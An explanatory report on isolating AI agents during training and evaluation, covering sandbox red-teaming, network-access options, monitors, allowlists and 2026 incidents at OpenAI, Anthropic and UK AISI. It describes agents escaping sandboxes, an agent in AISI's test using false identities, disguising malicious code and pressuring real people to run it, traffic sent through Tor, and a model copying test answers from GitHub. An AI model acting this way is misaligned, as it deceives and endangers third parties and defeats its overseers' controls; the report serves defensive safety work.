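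A check at the start of a run can be out of date by the end. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted up to 34 hours, and somebody could change a firewall rule in that time. If a tester checks an invariant once a day, a new gap stays open for 12 hours on average before the next check. OpenAI's agents may have needed only about a quarter of that time to get out in July. Checking every ten minutes reduces the average to five minutes, and each check takes only a few connection attempts. OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work.

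**Testers need to check the isolation again after any change.** A new container image, firewall rule or task can break an invariant, and so can a repair or an update to a supporting service. On 6 July, three attempts to get out through OpenAI's rebuilt mirror failed. This could have been mistaken for proof that the repair worked, but agents soon found another flaw. After a repair, a tester needs to check the whole invariant ("the mirror cannot reach the internet") as well as the route that the agents used last time.

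OpenAI applied a stricter version of this rule after the incident. It says it examined each research workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads involving its Astra models had still not met the new requirements.

### Red-teaming the sandbox

Invariant tests find only the gaps that somebody has thought of, so developers also use red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system with its owner's permission. The attack has to take place where success does no harm, such as in a copy of the test environment inside a second sandbox with no internet access or real credentials. The attackers' goal can be to reach a harmless file outside the inner sandbox.

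Anthropic made this part of the rules it set on 31 August for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Apart from continuous monitoring, the main rules are:

1. The sandbox should have no outside connection except to the model's interface, and the keys to that interface should stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
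2. The model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape.
3. The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution.
4. The prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network limits.

During the escape attempt, the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic wants evaluators to test the sandbox this way at length, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs.

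An impossible task gives an agent a motive to leave the sandbox, and the third rule removes that motive. The evaluator has to check this again if a target might go offline.

The fourth rule requires evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment. Neither enforces anything, but an instruction still applies if the configuration fails, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to dismiss real systems as fake. Anthropic has some evidence that this can help. When it replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear instruction might have less effect on Mythos 5, whose behaviour changed little when Anthropic added signs that its targets were real.

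Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally, and it has resumed outside testing. The rules alone don't prevent another misunderstanding like the one with Irregular, in which neither company knew the connection was open. A developer should ask its partner for the check's output, with the date and the machines covered, instead of an assurance that the sandbox is sealed. Irregular plans a clearer process for recording each exercise's set-up and assumptions and agreeing them with customers.

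In recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and is having unreleased models attack the virtual machines.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, partly to harden and red-team its research environments. It wants its models to do this work continuously, and to test software, supporting services and configuration together. Testing them together makes sense because agents can combine flaws that separate tests might miss. The escapes and flaws that OpenAI reported from its own tests in October were alarming, but they let the company fix what its earlier checks had missed.

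Red-teaming creates its own risk, because a successful tester leaves behind notes, working exploits and perhaps credentials. The developer should remove these as carefully as the leftovers of any other run. People should also compare the model's report with independent logs, in case the model found something it didn't mention.

### What a passed test shows

If a tester finds no way out of a sandbox, that is evidence only that it will hold agents no more capable or persistent than the tester. OpenAI saw this in an internal test in July, in which a new model worked on a public contest for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and after an hour it found a flaw in the sandbox that let it submit its work to the contest's public code repository. The sandbox would have seemed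 secure in a test with only the earlier models, which gave up on submitting, and might have seemed so in a half-hour test with the new one.

UK AISI found with SandboxEscapeBench, its set of container escape tasks, that giving models more tokens can significantly raise their success rate. A red team that uses a small token budget can therefore approve a sandbox that the same model would escape from in a long evaluation.

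If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a gap, a red team that makes 20 attempts will miss it 98% of the time, though a large evaluation would almost certainly find it. If all 20 attempts fail, the team can rule out, with 95% confidence, only gaps that it would find in more than about 14% of attempts.

Few developers can afford a red-teaming effort as large as the evaluation itself, but they can give testers advantages that the agent won't have. Testers can read the configuration files and source code, start with a stolen password, or start outside the sandbox, as some of OpenAI's agents did in October. Failures by these testers are stronger evidence of isolation than the same number of failures by testers who start inside the sandbox without such advantages.

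A developer can also test its red team by planting, say, ten known gaps of varying difficulty in a copy of the environment and counting how many the team finds. If a team finds no gaps in the real environment, that is stronger evidence of isolation when the team found nine of the planted gaps than when it found three. Without this kind of measure, the results are hard to interpret. CrowdStrike's record of no escapes, for example, could mean that its sandbox is strong or that its hacking agents are not good enough at escaping.

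It is easier to verify that a connection has been removed than that it is well guarded, which is another reason to prefer removal. An inspector can confirm that a machine has no network device, but not that a running service has no unknown flaws. Checking for a device also depends less on the tester's skill, and the result still holds for a more capable model, at least for routes that need such a device.

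Some results go out of date as models improve, as those for SandboxEscapeBench's hardest tasks did within two months. For each test the isolation passes, a developer should therefore record the model, token budget and number of attempts, and repeat the test before using a more capable model or allowing more tokens or attempts.

When the newest model is being tested, there may be no more capable model available to test its sandbox. Anthropic's rule that the model under test should attack its own sandbox is a sensible way to address this, but it works better for evaluations than for training. A model keeps changing during training, so it may be able to escape a sandbox that contained it a few days earlier.

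## How much network access a test should have

Checking that a connection doesn't exist is easier than checking that one is well guarded, so the simplest safe test would have no connections. But an agent may need tools, manuals or web pages, its commands have to reach the test environment, and testers have to get the results out. Developers therefore choose among four kinds of access.

| Access | What the agent can contact | What stays open | What the test loses |
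|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Only machines inside the test | Whatever carries the model or its commands in and the results out | Everything that nobody thought to bring in |
| Pre-loaded copies | Stored packages and web pages | The server that supplies the copies, if it has other connections | Live sites and recent information |
| Monitored gateway with a strict allowlist | A few named outside services | Every function of those services that the gateway doesn't block, and flaws in the gateway | Most of the web |
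| Live internet under supervision | Almost anything | Real people and systems, until somebody stops the run | Very little |

Testers often combine an air gap with pre-loaded copies, since an agent without tools can't do much.

Few tests of agents have a true air gap, because the model usually runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set-up in which only the model's tool calls, such as running code, are executed inside the sandbox. This requires a connection to carry commands in and output back, though it can be a narrow one.

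A developer can remove that connection by copying the model onto computers inside the air gap. This puts the agent close to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. An agent that took over the right machine could perhaps run unmonitored copies of itself. According to The Vanguard USA, the US government told operators in guidance from October 2026 to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights or running a model unmonitored.

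Testers can carry results out on a disk or send them over a one-way link. But the agent may have written some of the files, and a malicious file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. Testers should take out as little as possible, preferably a score and a plain-text log, and open these first on an isolated computer.

### AISI's test with live internet access, July 2026

In a July test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access, the most open kind, without supervision designed for it. The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. AISI ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's own systems. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same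 conditions as a capable human attacker.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine runs, about a fifth of all its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the most serious episode, which lasted 34.5 hours, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their coding assistants to run the code. One agent left public messages inviting other agents on the same challenge to cooperate, and later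 agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

A maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through the vigilance of people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. However, the behaviour had started on 25 July, so nearly all of the exposure came before the alert. A real-time monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

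Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) contrasts AISI's case with OpenAI's, in which agents broke out of a sandbox, and Anthropic's, in which a misconfiguration gave models internet access. AISI's agents used a connection that AISI had given them rather than breaking out of their sandbox, so a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference.

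The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI's technical report identifies five possible contributing factors. These include that AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier, weaker models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Any developer can make this mistake, because improvements in models can make a decision about access out of date even if the test stays the same.

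### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them. On 1 October, after about two months, AISI reported that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- Cyber ranges get fine-grained network controls. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations, so the ranges had been an exception. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas it used to be the default for cyber tests.
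- Monitors watch each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could then do. They also check that the intended solution works.

These changes allow most evaluation to resume, including tests with internet access if someone has justified it. AISI calls the work a first phase. By August it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and arranging an independent review by METR.

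AISI is also studying why the models behaved as they did, but it still expects test environments to prevent harm no matter how a model behaves (AISI, 2026).

### Proposals to disconnect by default

In October 2026, scientists published an open letter asking organisations that develop, operate or test models with cyber-attack abilities to disconnect those models from the internet as the initial default. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reports 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories expect future incidents to do more damage, particularly to exposed critical infrastructure, unless testing changes soon.

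The letter, which has no legal force, would allow some models to stay connected. The signatories want developers to consider how hard such a model's behaviour is to predict when deciding what it may do. They also want an international body to set standards for containment, record failures and later publish them. A shared record would help with problems like the one at Irregular, where one supplier's open connection affected several developers.

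OpenAI adopted a similar default for training. In November, it wrote that it considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. During training, the company knows least about how a model will behave, so it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring than on the model's alignment. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI sees a trade-off in live access, which helps teach a model to browse but also gives a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect systems outside OpenAI's control.

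OpenAI's rule falls short of complete isolation, which TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports isn't feasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. OpenAI had already removed live access when an agent got out through a misconfigured name server on 20 September.

OpenAI then had its own agents attack the environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect, so containment still depends partly on somebody acting on an alarm.

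OpenAI intends to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but, as Engadget notes, the company hasn't described them. Unless a developer sets conditions in advance, commercial pressure could decide when access is broadened. The developer could require, for example, that its monitor block at least 99 of 100 staged violations before they take effect, and that a red team with a stated budget fail to get past the gateway.

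### The US agencies' allowlist

On 16 October, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. They are aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The agencies recommend limiting network access to a strict allowlist and sending any access that a task requires through a monitored gateway. According to The Vanguard USA, they also advise operators to:

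- give agents only the information, systems and tools that their tasks need, and use infrastructure once only where possible
- place tripwires that reveal agents outside their intended limits
- have rules for shutting agents down, including when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it
- confirm before restarting agents that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work
- start or resume a training run or evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

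The practices define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises an operator's explicit or implicit limits. The UK case appears to fit this definition even though no agent escaped from AISI's sandbox, so a developer that counted only sandbox escapes would have missed it.

If a test needs nothing from outside, the letter and the agencies' practices lead to the same result, because a strict allowlist would be empty. They could differ when a live service would make a test easier or more realistic. The letter's default requires someone to justify connecting the model at all, while under the agencies' practices the question is which destinations the task requires.

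An allowlist alone might not have prevented the worst part of AISI's incident, the attempt to plant malicious code on GitHub. The allowlist would have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service that one agent used to send files to people, but an agent that downloads security tools may well need GitHub. To permit downloads from GitHub while refusing new accounts, comments and proposed code changes, the gateway would have had to inspect each request as well as its destination. The gateway can also have unknown flaws, as OpenAI's package mirror did, so the reachable set should include the gateway and everything it can contact.

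### What isolation costs

A test without internet access may understate what a real attacker could do with the same model, because attackers can read documentation, download tools and rent servers. If a developer releases a model with weak safeguards because it scored poorly in an isolated test, other people bear the consequences. This is the best argument for realistic tests, and AISI had it in mind when it gave its agents internet access.

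Internet access can also make a score too high. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a sandbox based on AISI's testing framework and copied the answers to its test from GitHub. A higher score with internet access therefore doesn't prove that isolation had kept the model from using a skill.

Testers can estimate how much isolation lowers a score by recording what the agent tried to use and couldn't. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks offline, and in 12 of those it looked for a tool that the sandbox lacked. The testers add the missing tools and repeat the 12 tasks several times. For comparison, they repeat some of the other failed tasks equally often. If the agent now solves three of the 12 and none of the others, isolation probably lowered the score by about three points. The estimate may be too low, because an agent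 that knows it is offline may not look for a tool.

Missing resources can also make a task impossible and give the agent a reason to probe its sandbox. Before a test begins, testers should run a known solution inside the isolated environment. On a connected workstation, the solution might work only because a program downloaded a missing file without anyone noticing.

Isolation also slows research. In August, OpenAI said its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, but then had to examine each workload.

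In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained that nearly all his posts on X drew replies telling the company to unplug its models. He explained that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

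Adler's objection is strong against a complete air gap but weaker against what OpenAI did. The company cut its models off from the live internet but kept some restricted connections for its own operations, so its researchers presumably don't have to move to Iowa. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy on 23 October.

Too little isolation also delays research. AISI's highest-risk tests stopped for about two months, and OpenAI's most advanced training stopped from late September to 1 October. A fair comparison would count these pauses as a drawback of open access. Neither organisation has published how much isolation or the pauses delayed its work overall, so outsiders can't tell which caused more delay.

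### Recorded websites and simulated networks

Testers can get some of the realism they want without the live internet. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of stored web pages in which models can practise browsing and searching. It says live access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Stored pages are enough when the task is to find a fact or read a manual.

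Recorded pages work less well when the agent has to do something on a site, because the recording doesn't include responses to forms that nobody submitted while it was being made. For such tasks, a tester can run a working imitation of the site with invented users and data. OpenAI's new approach includes simulated web environments as well as stored pages. Simulated sites take more work to build than recordings, and they need the same isolation as any other machine the agent can attack.

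Cyber ranges do the same for company networks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved beyond public capture-the-flag exercises because they lacked realism and complexity, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. AISI's ranges use several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. A closed environment can contain all of these, so isolating a test often sacrifices less realism than it might seem to.

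Simulations can include third parties too. In September 2026, AISI published a test, run entirely in simulation, of whether models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. One of its agents had targeted a real project in such an attack in July. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than the company's earlier models. Simulating the attacks let AISI compare models on this behaviour without putting another maintainer at risk.

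A simulation is useful only if it is convincing enough, and agents can be good at working out where they are. In April, AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to conceal its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. An agent that recognises a simulation may behave better or worse than it would elsewhere, which makes the result harder to apply to the real world. Live access would remove this doubt but expose real people to whatever the agent does.

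### Access for three tests

An agent that has to fill in a spreadsheet from published statistics needs the source files and ordinary office software, and no network access apart from the link to its model. If the figures have to be recent, staff can download the files shortly before the run. Before the run starts, they should confirm that the spreadsheet can be completed from those files and that no connection leads outside. The run should have its own virtual machine, no credentials that work elsewhere and no place to leave notes for other runs. A simple monitor can end the run at any attempt to open another connection, since the task never requires one. These precautions can be needed even for office work. OpenAI's trouble in May began with a spreadsheet task whose files the agent could not get.

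In an exercise with a known vulnerability, the agent must write an exploit for a particular program. It needs the program, its source code, a compiler, a debugger and manuals, all of which staff can load in advance. Internet access would make the result invalid if the agent could copy an exploit somebody had already published. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could do with public information can add selected publications to the preloaded material and report that score separately.

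This exercise needs stronger controls than the spreadsheet one because it calls for the same skills as escaping the sandbox. The vulnerable program should run on a separate machine that only this run can attack. Any package mirror should be read-only and have no outside connection. Before the run, testers should supervise the model as it tries to break out of the sandbox, with a second sandbox around the first. A monitor should end the run if the agent attacks anything except its target, and someone with the authority to stop the whole test should be on call.

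A simulated attack on a company network needs the most preparation. The range can contain office computers, servers, email, defensive tools and imitation employees, together with a small invented internet of stored pages and working sites. It still needs no live internet access. In addition to the controls for the vulnerability exercise, testers should check for outside connections from every machine in the range. They should also place tripwires, destroy the entire range after each run, and check beforehand that the fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one.

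Some questions may still require the live internet, such as how much an agent can find out about a real company from public sources. The tester should first ask what decision the answer would change. If the test is still worthwhile, the tester should get the company's consent and use a gateway that permits only page requests to named sites. A monitor should check each request before it leaves, and a person should watch the run. Tests of whether an agent would deceive or pressure people should stay in simulation, because the strangers it might contact cannot consent.

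The risk of a violation also grows with the number of live runs. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI included unsanctioned actions. At that rate, five similar runs would have about a 69% chance of including at least one. This estimate is rough because some agents built on what others had left behind and some prompts were faulty. It is still high enough that a tester should expect a violation and be able to block the first one.
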